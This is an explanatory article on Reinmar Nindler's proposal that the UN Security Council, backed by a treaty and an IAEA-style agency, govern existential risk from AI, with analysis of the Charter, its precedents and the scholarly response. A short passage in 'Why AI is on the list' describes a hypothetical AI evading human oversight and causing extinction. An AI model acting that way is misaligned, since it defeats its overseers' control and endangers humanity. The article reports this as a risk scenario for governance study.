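# Reinmar Nindler's case that the United Nations can manage existential risk from AI

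## What did Nindler ask about the United Nations and existential risk?

In 2019 the legal scholar Reinmar Nindler asked whether the United Nations (UN), and especially its Security Council, could govern existential risks, which are risks that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically curtail humanity's future. The UN was founded in 1945, has 193 member states and exists mainly to keep international peace. Nindler's article in the *International Community Law Review* (volume 21, issue 1, pages 5–34), "The United Nation's Capability to Manage Existential Risks", takes artificial intelligence (AI) as its main case.

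His answer is less clear, because this account relies on later scholars who cite or summarise him, not on the article itself, and none of them reports an overall verdict. The fullest summary is in Maas and Villalobos's *International AI Institutions* (2023), a review of proposals for new international bodies on AI. By their account, Nindler wanted a treaty on safe AI research, an international agency to enforce it and, in extreme cases, force under the Security Council's powers. This suggests he thought the UN could manage the risk, but only with a new treaty and agency. He probably wouldn't have proposed these if he thought the UN could already manage it, or made the Security Council the last resort if he thought the UN never could. This is an inference from his proposal, and his own conclusion may have been more doubtful or more confident.

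### Two kinds of very large risk

Writers on the subject usually distinguish existential risk from global catastrophic risk, the risk of very large worldwide harm that humanity might survive. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey of how international bodies cover such dangers, defines a global catastrophe as the loss of 10% or more of the world's population, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, well below that threshold.

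A risk can be existential without killing everyone, for example if a few million people survived a disaster but their descendants never rebuilt anything like the present world. Rhodes and Kemp suggest that a global collapse of civilisation might be the lower bound for existential risk, because nobody knows how a collapse would unfold among states that hold weapons of mass destruction. In practice, the line between a global catastrophe and an existential one is blurry. A war that kills a tenth of humanity is existential only if the survivors never recover, and nobody could tell during the war whether they would. The distinction matters less to a lawyer than it might to a philosopher, since the same UN organs would have to deal with either kind of disaster.

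### Why AI is on the list

*Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could end humanity, describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe. The first is war, which people could use AI to make more destructive, or which AI could help escalate. The second is that AI could speed up other sciences, such as biology, faster than anyone can understand or govern the results. The third, loss of control, has the most direct link to extinction. In this scenario, developers build a system that can act on its own and plan better than any human, but whose goals do not fully match human ones. Because human oversight would obstruct those goals, the system might evade it and then alter the Earth's environment on a scale that people could not survive. It could do this out of indifference to people, without being hostile to them. Much of the legal writing uses the word "superintelligence" for AI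 whose abilities greatly exceed those of humans.

Governments have expressed similar worries. According to *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, Britain named misuse and loss of control as the two key concerns when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

Competition between states could make both worse. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that most scholars avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They prefer "technology race". One of the works, a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, combines the security dilemma of the nuclear arms race with a patent race, in which whoever finishes first wins the prize. In this model, spending on safety can *raise* the overall risk, because it encourages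 a state to deploy a less mature system sooner. Rivals who are nearly level are a particular danger.

None of this shows how likely a catastrophe is, and states disagree about that. Hatz found that this lack of consensus is a common objection to borrowing from nuclear governance. The danger of atomic bombs was obvious after Hiroshima, but an international body for AI would have to act on a danger that some of its members may think remote or imaginary.

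### Why one state might not be enough

The usual case for international action is economic. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford University, argued in a report on existential risk that reducing the risk of disaster is a global public good, so individual nations will tend to underinvest in it. The benefits of a public good reach everyone, including those who paid nothing for it.

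As an invented example, suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and spares the world an expected loss of $100 billion. The world as a whole should pay for it. But a country with 4% of the world's people, roughly the share of the United States, would receive only about $4 billion of the benefit if the losses fell evenly, so it would lose about $6 billion by paying for the measure alone. In general, a measure with cost *C* and worldwide benefit *B* is worth taking whenever *B* > *C*, but a state that receives a share *s* of the benefit gains from acting alone only if *sB* > *C*. If a measure meets the first condition but no state meets the second, it goes undone unless states agree to share the cost.

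The argument implies that governments will provide some safety, but too little. When extinction is at stake, *B* is so large that even 4% of it could justify a great deal of spending by a single government. But the yearly risk looks small, which makes it easy to put off acting. The Future of Humanity Institute's report adds that a constant risk of one in a thousand each year accumulates to nearly one in ten over a century.

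*International Institutions for Advanced AI* makes a related argument about externalities, meaning harms to people who had no part in the decision. A company in one country can build a system whose failure would harm people in every other country, and its own government has no particular duty to consider their losses. Racing between states adds to the problem, because a state that slows down alone gives up its lead.

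All of this supports cooperation between states, but not necessarily through the UN. Maas and Villalobos point to other routes, including national rules that reach beyond a country's borders, such as export controls on AI chips, and clubs of like-minded states, such as the G7. A club can move faster than 193 governments, but the evidence Hatz reviews suggests that an arrangement among advanced states risks deepening global divisions. Critics make the same complaint about the nuclear regime. Nearly every state belongs to the UN, and its Security Council can make decisions that bind even states that disagree with them.

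### What the UN's organs can do

The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, sets the powers of the UN's organs. It separates the power to discuss a danger from the power to give orders about it, and most of Nindler's question depends on that separation.

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 10 of the Charter, the Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations. Article 11 extends this to the general principles of peace and security, including disarmament, but the Assembly must refer any question that calls for action to the Security Council. Article 12 bars it from making recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Council is handling, though the Assembly has come to read that limit loosely. Under Article 13, it starts studies and encourages the development of international law. According to Maas and Villalobos,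 the Elders, a group of former world leaders, have urged states to use this power for AI by having the Assembly ask the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, to draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. Article 14 allows the Assembly to recommend measures for the peaceful adjustment of any situation, whatever its origin, that it thinks likely to impair the general welfare, and this is broad enough to include dangers from laboratory research.

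The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, however large the majority, so states are not obliged to follow them. The Assembly can create its own bodies, as it did in August 2025 with a scientific panel on AI, but such a panel can only inform governments.

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 24, the member states give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. This provision makes the Council attractive to anyone worried about a state that refuses to cooperate. But it covers only decisions. A resolution that only urges or recommends creates no duty, so lawyers look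 closely at the verbs. The Council's strongest measures, sanctions and military force, come from Chapter VII of the Charter and have their own conditions.

The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, cannot give orders to governments or companies. But Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council's attention any matter that, in his or her opinion, may threaten international peace and security, and the Council's rules of procedure then require a meeting. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of whether states must regulate AI, cites a speech in which Secretary-General António Guterres urged world leaders to deal with the "existential threat" from AI's unchecked development. Such an appeal may carry weight, but it does not by itself put anything before the Council.

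Under Article 27, a substantive decision of the Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, with no permanent member voting against it. Each permanent member therefore has a veto, and can defeat a draft that the other fourteen members support. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, so a draft with nine votes in favour can pass even if permanent members abstain. Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but no veto applies to them. A single permanent member therefore cannot keep AI off the agenda, though it can block any substantive decision about it. The Council's AI briefings of July 2023 and December 2024 did not test the rule because neither involved a vote, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

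Judging by Rhodes and Kemp's survey from the same year as Nindler's article, little of this machinery dealt with existential risk when he wrote. They say the Security Council has a mandate over risks that arise from conflict. The UN's disaster-reduction office concentrated on smaller natural hazards. No central body had the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate a response to them, and international law had no direct rules on the development of AI at or above human level. Whether the Council's mandate extends from armed conflict to a technology is a separate legal question. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) already describes AI in terms that would fit that mandate, listing strategic security, international peace and "even human survival" among the things AI may threaten.

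### The legal studies that came before

Few people had studied this question before Nindler. Rhodes and Kemp count only "a handful of studies" on whether international law or the UN is fit to deal with existential or global catastrophic risks. They cite Nindler on the UN and, on international law, Grant Wilson's 2013 article in the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal* about minimising such risks from emerging technologies.

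Wilson proposed a single "Emerging Technologies Treaty" that would cover AI along with other dangerous fields. As Maas and Villalobos describe it, an existing international organisation could house the treaty, or states could set it up separately. A body of experts would decide whether there were reasonable grounds for concern about a line of research. If so, states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it. This would spare states from negotiating a new treaty for each new danger, and the experts could act on a reasonable worry without waiting for proof of harm. The plan's weakness is that, like any treaty, it would bind only the states that join, and a state set on risky research has the most reason to stay out.

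*The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* dealt directly with superintelligence. J.-G. Castel, an emeritus law professor, and Matthew Castel, a practising lawyer, both in Toronto, wrote it in late 2015, while states were discussing limits on autonomous weapons. They doubted that superintelligence would ever be banned, because the United States, China and Russia would want the economic advantage and because, they thought, history shows that blocking research does not stop technology. They had little more faith in conventions that restrict research, which they thought difficult to monitor and control. They explained this difficulty only for a ban or limits on autonomous weapons, arguing that almost any engineer with a personal computer could develop such weapons in secret, far from inspectors. That worry applies poorly to the most advanced AI systems, which need large numbers of specialised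 chips. Several writers in Hatz's review now see those chips as the most promising thing to inspect.

Castel and Castel instead wanted all members of the UN to conduct research jointly. They also argued that international law should treat superintelligence as the "common heritage of mankind", the status that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the deep seabed. No state or company could then appropriate it, but public bodies and firms could develop it for peaceful purposes under licence from a new international authority.

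Castel and Castel's precedents are weaker than they look. The article cites the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider as proof that such collaboration has already happened, but its footnotes list only the United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and the European Union as partners in the space station, and eight countries as the main public contributors to the genome project. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea convention. Castel and Castel also concede that agreement outside allied groups can be difficult, which is a serious problem for a plan that depends on the United States, China and Russia working together on the most valuable technology any of them has.

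Both earlier proposals need states to consent to something new, and neither offers much if an important state refuses. Castel and Castel's article mentions the Security Council's permanent members only in a footnote, about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Nindler also wanted a new treaty and a new agency, but he asked what the UN's existing organs could contribute. One of these, the Security Council, has an authority that the other plans lack, because under Article 25 the UN's members have already agreed to carry out its decisions. The Council could therefore impose a duty even on a state that refused to sign an AI treaty. Only the five permanent members can veto such a decision, but they include the United States and China, the two main rivals in AI.

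## Does the UN Charter let the Security Council act on risk from AI?

The Charter probably lets the Security Council act on risk from AI. It leaves the Council to decide what counts as a "threat to the peace", and the Council has already applied that phrase to terrorism, the spread of weapons and an epidemic. The case is strongest where AI might help people build weapons of mass destruction, and weaker where the danger is losing control of AI, which has never happened.

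Only one step of the argument can be credited to Nindler. According to Maas and Villalobos, he wanted force under the Council's powers to be an option in extreme cases. The other steps come from the Charter, and he may have argued them differently.

### From a finding to an order

The Security Council's power to give orders about a threat comes mainly from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter (Articles 39 to 51). Under Article 39, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter doesn't define these terms. A threat to the peace is the easiest to establish because it doesn't require an attack to have happened, so it is the category that matters for AI.

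After a finding, the Council can order measures short of force under Article 41. The article lists measures such as cutting off trade, transport and communications, but the Council can order others. According to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to Council practice, the Council has also used Article 41 to create war crimes tribunals and a compensation fund, and it can aim sanctions at groups and individuals as well as states. Article 41 would easily cover an embargo on advanced chips or a freeze on an AI company's assets.

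Article 42 allows force if the Council considers that measures under Article 41, such as sanctions, "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The Council can therefore skip sanctions if it thinks they would fail. Nindler's last resort depends on this power. The Charter's drafters expected states to place troops at the Council's disposal under special agreements, but no state ever concluded one, so the Council can only authorise willing governments to act. It is hard to imagine any government volunteering to close a data centre by force in a nuclear-armed state.

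Article 25 requires member states to comply with the Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts their Charter obligations above those in any other international agreement. If the Council ordered a chip embargo, an exporting country would have to stop shipping chips even if a trade treaty required it to continue.

Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", which seems to cover how a government regulates its software companies. But the article exempts "enforcement measures under Chapter VII". A critic could object that a general duty to pass AI laws is not enforcement, since no state has yet done anything wrong. Council practice weighs against this objection, because the Council has repeatedly told every state what criminal laws to pass.

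### Can AI count as a threat to the peace?

The danger from AI is very different from the classic threat of an army massing on a border. Much of it is non-military, its size is uncertain, the worst of it lies in the future, and private companies create most of it. No Council precedent has all of these features, though several have some.

The broadest language dates from 31 January 1992, when the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. In the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), its members agreed that "non-military sources of instability" in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields had become threats to peace and security. However, the statement was not a binding decision, and the members left these problems to the whole UN membership, working through "the appropriate bodies". In a later passage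 that is closer to AI, the members describe the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction as a threat and commit themselves to preventing the spread of technology used to research or produce such weapons. An AI model that could guide someone through making a pathogen might count as such technology.

The Council went further over Ebola. On 18 September 2014 it unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which found that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, even though no army or weapon was involved. The Council reasoned that the outbreak could reverse peacebuilding and lead to civil unrest in the worst-hit countries. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) gives the reasoning in full. A similar argument for AI would not be hard to write, since a disaster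 on the scale Nindler had in mind would destabilise every government it reached.

But the Ebola outbreak was already under way when the Council acted. Cases were doubling every three weeks, and the presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had written to ask for help. The United States and China are unlikely to ask the Council for help with their own AI companies. The resolution also did not invoke Chapter VII, and it urged states to act rather than ordering them to. So the Ebola case supports a finding that AI threatens international peace, but gives little support for ordering states to act on it.

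The precedents for orders are the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* and *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. The Council adopted the first 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Acting under Chapter VII, it treated any act of international terrorism as a threat and decided that all states must make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The resolution named no country and set no end date. Lawyers call this a legislative resolution because it imposes general duties on all states instead of responding to a particular crisis. An AI resolution would need to do something similar, placing duties on governments that concern what private people do. However, the Council adopted Resolution 1373 when an attack had just demonstrated the danger.

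Resolution 1540 is the closest match. The Council found that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat, and it required every state to pass laws against non-state actors making or acquiring them. States also had to account for sensitive materials, guard them and control their export. The Council acted out of concern that terrorists "may acquire" such weapons, which shows that a possible future event can support binding duties. Chatham House explained in a briefing on the resolution that the finding followed the precedent of the 1992 declaration and allowed the Council to lay down binding rules under Chapter VII. A mild statement about AI might one day serve as a precedent in the same way.

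The comparison with Resolution 1540 fails because governments disagree about whether the gravest danger from AI exists at all. In 2004, nobody doubted that a nuclear bomb would kill people, and the only question was whether terrorists would get one. AI is also harder to control. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that Resolution 1540 does not account for AI technologies that are intangible and have both civilian and military uses. Someone can send a trained model abroad as a file, without passing the border checks that can stop a centrifuge.

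Article 39 does not require a threat to be military, certain or immediate, and according to the UN's guide to practice, the Council identifies "potential or generic threats". How the article applies to AI is not settled. One realistic next step for the Council, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, is to clarify how conflict dynamics that involve AI relate to findings under Article 39.

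### Is the Council allowed to make law?

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 are the best precedents for AI, but they are also the ones lawyers dispute most. Critics object that the Charter's drafters created the Council to deal with particular crises, not to legislate. The Council's earlier practice gives this objection some support. In the 1990s it administered territories, drew borders and set up courts, but Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, found that until 2001 it always did so in response to a conflict in a particular place. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, quotes Costa Rica's representative as saying that with Resolution 1373 the Council had legislated for the rest of the international community for the first time in history.

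Resolution 1540 met more resistance. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, names nine states that objected, including India, Pakistan, Mexico and Switzerland. India wrote to the Council the day before the vote that it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed. The United States and China might well take the same position on AI, and unlike India, they could veto a resolution.

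Defenders can point to the Charter's wording. Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace", with no limit of place or time, and Article 24 gives the Council its responsibility so that the UN can take "prompt and effective action". The Council could hardly take such action against terrorism, which has no fixed location, if it could act only on crises in a particular place. In 2004 Britain instead denied that Resolution 1540 was legislation, describing it as a cooperative way to strengthen existing treaties. That description is hard to reconcile with the resolution's text, in which the Council decides what "all States shall" do. Hou (2022), in *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator*, openly defends the Council's lawmaking role, which seems more honest.

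Wang takes a position between the two. Wang denies that the Council has gained a general power to legislate and thinks that political changes have made any expansion impossible. In Wang's view, the Council's experience with Resolution 1540 has led it to largely avoid legislative resolutions over the past decade. But Wang argues that the existing ones still bind states, even if the Council used its power for a purpose other than the intended one. If Wang is right, an AI resolution would probably bind states once adopted, and the difficulty would be getting the Council to adopt it.

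The Council also faces legal limits. The main authority on them is the case of Duško Tadić, whom the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried for crimes in Bosnia. Tadić argued that the Council had no right to create the tribunal under Chapter VII, as it had done. The trial judges refused to consider this argument. According to the summary in *Chapter VII. Decisions and Advisory Opinions of International Tribunals*, they held that no international court could review such decisions and that finding a threat to the peace was a political matter.

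The appeal judges disagreed in October 1995. They held that they could assess whether the Council had acted lawfully, at least when deciding whether their own tribunal had authority. They dismissed the "political question" argument as a remnant of very old arbitration treaties, in a passage that the IRMCT's *Political questions as non-justiciable disputes* reproduces. They ruled against Tadić because they found that the Council had acted lawfully.

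Article 24 limits the Council by requiring it to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. This would rule out a finding made in bad faith, such as declaring a rival's AI industry a threat merely to damage it commercially, but probably not a finding based on serious scientific warnings, even if they were disputed.

No article of the Charter gives the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, a routine power to review the Council's decisions. Under Article 96 the General Assembly can request the Court's opinion on a legal question, but the opinion is advisory. This lack of review makes it easier for the Council to act quickly on AI, but it also gives states that distrust the Council a reason to delay. National and regional courts can still obstruct its decisions. In 2008 the European Union's top court annulled the EU measure that carried out Council sanctions against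 the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, because the EU had not respected his right to be heard. An AI company that lost its licence could try a similar challenge.

### A hypothetical licensing resolution

Suppose the Council adopted a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 that required all states to license the training of the most capable AI models. This example is invented, and no such resolution exists.

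The resolution would open with a finding that unlicensed development of these models is a threat to international peace and security. It would need nine votes and no veto. The drafters would be tempted to base the finding on terrorists' use of AI, which every permanent member could support, and leave out loss of control, which some might not believe in. That would make the resolution easier to pass, but it could then cover only the less extreme danger.

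The Council would then decide that all states shall prohibit anyone from training a model above a certain size without a licence. Copying the wording of Resolution 1540 would be a mistake, because its duty to prohibit covers only a "non-State actor", defined as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That wording would not cover a military AI programme, and might not cover a company working for its government. The drafters would have to include public bodies expressly, and the governments with the largest military programmes would have the most reason to refuse.

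The drafters would also have to define which AI models the resolution covers. Resolution 1540 could rely on existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but AI has no equivalent. If the drafters required a licence for any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, developers who later learned to train an equally capable model with 10²⁵ would not need one. Somebody would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each change might need another Council vote unless the resolution let a committee do it.

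National parliaments would then write the rules. Resolution 1540 required "appropriate effective laws" and left each state to interpret the phrase. If one country demanded months of safety testing and another gave a licence to anyone who paid a fee, both could claim to have complied, and developers could move to the second country. A resolution on AI would therefore need to set minimum conditions for a licence, which would make it look even more like legislation.

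A committee of the Council's fifteen members would follow progress. The Resolution 1540 committee began with a two-year term, which the Council extended in 2006. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540* describes all states as obliged to report to the committee, but the resolution only "calls upon" them to send a first report within six months. Wang notes that the committee's 2016 review covered 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each of the UN's 193 members. An AI committee could have a shorter list, since few countries train the largest models. But it would mostly rely on what governments chose to write about themselves, unless an inspection agency could check their reports.

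Suppose a state lets a company train a model in secret, and another government finds out. Nothing would happen automatically. In Resolution 1540 the Council only expressed its intention to take "further decisions which may be required". It could call for the training to stop as a provisional measure under Article 40 while it looked into the facts. After that it could order a chip embargo under Article 41 and, in theory, authorise force under Article 42. Each step would need a new vote. Under Article 27 a party to a dispute must abstain from decisions on its peaceful settlement, but that rule does not extend to Chapter VII, so a permanent member could veto sanctions against itself. The scheme might work reasonably well against a small state with no powerful allies, but it would fail against the countries where the most advanced models are built.

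### A power to act and a duty to act

The Council may use these powers, but nobody can make it do so. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, law professors in Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges each state to regulate AI's extinction risk, whether or not the Council votes.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden begin with the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that this has since become a general principle of international law that also covers dangerous technologies. Critics of AI regulation reply that AI's benefits are certain and its existential danger is speculative. But Cass Sunstein, whose criticism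 of the principle these critics build on, accepts it for catastrophic risks that nobody can assign a probability to.

The other ground is the right to life. Human rights bodies have held that states must protect people from foreseeable threats as well as refrain from killing them. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2019 that a state can violate this duty even if nobody dies. It has considered a claim about sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to dangerous activities such as running a waste site, and expects governments to regulate their licensing, operation, security and supervision. Similar regulation of AI would come close to the national law in the hypothetical resolution. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for harm abroad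 that starts on their territory.

The weakest step in the argument is extending the precautionary principle from the environment to AI. The article's footnotes cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. They also cite a scholar who thinks the principle applies only to the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in the context of environmental harm too. Without the principle, the argument has to rely on a test of foreseeability, and a government that thinks extinction from AI is science fiction will deny that it is foreseeable. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes applied a stricter test, requiring a "real and immediate risk" to life in cases about police protection of particular people.

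The duty would also be hard to enforce where it matters most. It binds states, so it would affect companies only through national law, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden accept. China has signed but never ratified the civil and political rights treaty, although Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the right to life binds every state as customary international law. Neither China nor the United States lets individuals bring complaints against it to the Human Rights Committee.

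## What did Nindler propose, and how have other scholars received it?

Nindler proposed a treaty on safe AI research and development, and an International Enforcement Agency to carry it out. The human rights duty has no body whose job is to check what governments do, and the agency would fill that role. Later scholars have cited the proposal but hardly discussed it. They have said much more about the underlying idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

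### The treaty and the agency

According to *International AI Institutions*, the agency would also draft safety protocols. Nindler pointed to the IAEA and the commission preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as precedents.

The agency's mission would be to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of artificial intelligence to peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure that its assistance did not further any military purpose. The wording is almost identical to that of the mission in the IAEA's founding statute, with "artificial intelligence" in place of "atomic energy". The IAEA both promotes and polices nuclear technology, so an agency with the same mission would have to do both for AI. That might attract poorer states, which could accept inspections in return for help with AI. But an agency meant to spread AI might be slow to call for a halt.

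The military clause covers only the agency's own assistance, so a military laboratory that never asked for help could carry on as before. In the nuclear field, a separate agreement, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, forbids most states from building nuclear weapons. The mission also doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, so Nindler's treaty would have to address them.

The test-ban commission is a more unusual precedent because its treaty has never entered into force. It still runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect a nuclear explosion from far away. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. So a technical body can do useful work for decades without a treaty in force, but the two main rivals in AI have already held up one agreement of this kind.

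Nindler's plan was fairly moderate for its time, as the agency would be a more ordinary treaty body than some other scholars proposed. Maas and Villalobos describe an early proposal by Turchin and colleagues for a UN-backed agency that would amount to a world government designed to contain AI. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted a global watchdog with authority to intercept and stop illegal attempts to build AI with general, human-level abilities.

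### What an AI inspector would do

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares all its nuclear material. For AI, a state might declare its large data centres, the specialised chips in them and any plans to train a model above a certain size.

IAEA inspectors then check the declaration. They measure material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They want to notice in time if enough material for a bomb goes missing, an amount the IAEA sets at eight kilograms for plutonium. Inspectors of AI could count chips and examine records of what the chips had computed. But AI has no equivalent threshold. The number of chips shows how much computing a state can do, which is only a rough guide to whether a model is dangerous. The agency would also have to test the models themselves, and its safety protocols would have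 to define what counts as passing.

A state can also hide sites from inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to some undeclared places. The AI equivalent would be to search for hidden data centres using satellite images and records of electricity use and chip sales.

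If inspectors find a violation, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find the state in non-compliance, call on it to remedy the violation, and report it to the Security Council. An AI board might do the same to a government that let a company skip the required safety tests. The case would then depend on the Council's Chapter VII powers.

The last steps can be slow. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council the following February, but the Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. An AI company could release several new models in those fifteen months. The Board reported North Korea in 1993, but the Council did not impose nuclear sanctions until 2006, after the country had tested a bomb.

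The biggest problem with copying this system is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept full inspections. The five nuclear powers it recognises, which are also the Council's five permanent members, open only the civilian sites they choose. An exact copy for AI would therefore exempt the United States and China from full inspections. Nindler's agency would have to inspect the most powerful states more thoroughly than the IAEA ever has.

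Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, also started from the IAEA but gave his agency a more specific target. As Maas and Villalobos summarise his plan, the main "red line" would cover lethal weapons without meaningful human control and AI systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable. The agency would set safety standards, share information, give early warning of emergencies and develop the forensic skills to trace a "rogue" AI to whoever was responsible. Tracing is a useful addition because the Council can hardly act against a state if nobody knows where the system came from, but it helps only after something has gone wrong and would be useless after an extinction.

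### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

In her review of research that draws nuclear lessons for AI, Hatz lists ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model. Nindler's is the earliest, published two years before Chesterman's. She also groups Nindler's work with three other works that use nuclear precedents for functions such as safety standards, monitoring, safeguards and verification. She doesn't say which of these functions Nindler proposed.

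Many of the critics Hatz reviews object that AI is a general-purpose technology. The chips that train a dangerous model can also train one that reads medical scans, so inspectors can't treat the equipment as suspicious. Biology has a similar problem. According to Rhodes and Kemp, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system because negotiations for one failed in the early 2000s, and it had a support staff of three when they wrote. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspections, had an organisation of about 500 people and a yearly budget of around €70 million. Nindler was right to want an agency as well as a treaty, but governments don't always agree to create one.

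AI is also hard to detect, since software can be copied and gives off no radiation. The best answer is to monitor the hardware. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Baker, who thinks the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if inspections focus on chips and the technical methods are developed early. Sastry and colleagues add that only a few companies make the most advanced chips, which makes the supply easier to control. But they point out that chips are harder to find than uranium, and that anyone can run a trained model once its developer has released it. Hardware checks are more promising for preventing a dangerous model than for containing one, because inspecting data centres would do little once thousands of people had downloaded it.

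Another objection is that private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. An international agency usually has states as its members, so it could enter a company's data centre only with the government's agreement, and the company would worry about its trade secrets. To get round this, Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify countries, each of which would regulate its own companies. Countries without a certificate would face trade barriers. This protects secrets better than foreign inspectors would, but it relies on national regulators being honest about companies their governments may want to see win. It also assumes that other countries would be willing to shut out American or Chinese AI.

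Critics also object that states disagree about the risks of AI, and nuclear history suggests that even agreement would not be enough. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN, which would have given an international organisation control of nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, write that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading further.

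The Baruch Plan would also have removed the veto over punishing violators, a change the Soviet Union opposed. Nindler's plan is easier for the permanent members to accept because they would keep their veto over its last resort, force authorised by the Security Council.

Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies are not very alike. Scholars can draw on nuclear history for a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry and deterrence, and for warnings from failed plans such as Baruch's. The history also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing the most powerful technology of their time to an international body.

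This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to Nindler's proposed agency. Hatz says that these uses don't require the close similarity that copying a policy would. Nindler went beyond drawing lessons and adopted the IAEA's design, even the wording of its mission. The differences between nuclear technology and AI therefore matter a great deal to the proposal, and most of the analyses Hatz reviews stress the limits of the IAEA model.

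The idea has remained popular anyway. In 2023 OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes both events but predicts that several institutions will share the work.

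Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, also doubts that one agency could deal with problems as different as biometric surveillance and autonomous weapons. He would rather have existing UN agencies start their own AI programmes. This objection is strongest against an agency that covers all of AI. Nindler's agency would have a narrower subject, safe research and development, which no existing UN agency has an obvious claim to. But Nabil also warns that a global agency would struggle with the competing priorities of a divided UN membership, and a narrower subject wouldn't solve that problem.

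### Who has cited the article?

At least four later works cite Nindler's article, but none discusses his legal argument at length. Even Maas and Villalobos's account is only about two sentences long. Hatz names him twice, both times in a list. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, include the article in a review of 86 documents selected from an initial 1,781. They wanted to record which large-scale risks academics describe, and deliberately did not judge whether any of them was plausible. The article's inclusion therefore shows that it was relevant to their search, but is not evidence of whether its proposals would work.

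Of the four, only Rhodes and Kemp criticise him, and they do so indirectly. They say that the handful of earlier studies, including his, relied on "more of a cursory overview" and did not systematically examine how well governance covers different hazards and vulnerabilities. Because they criticise these studies as a group, it is hard to know how much of the criticism they meant for Nindler in particular.

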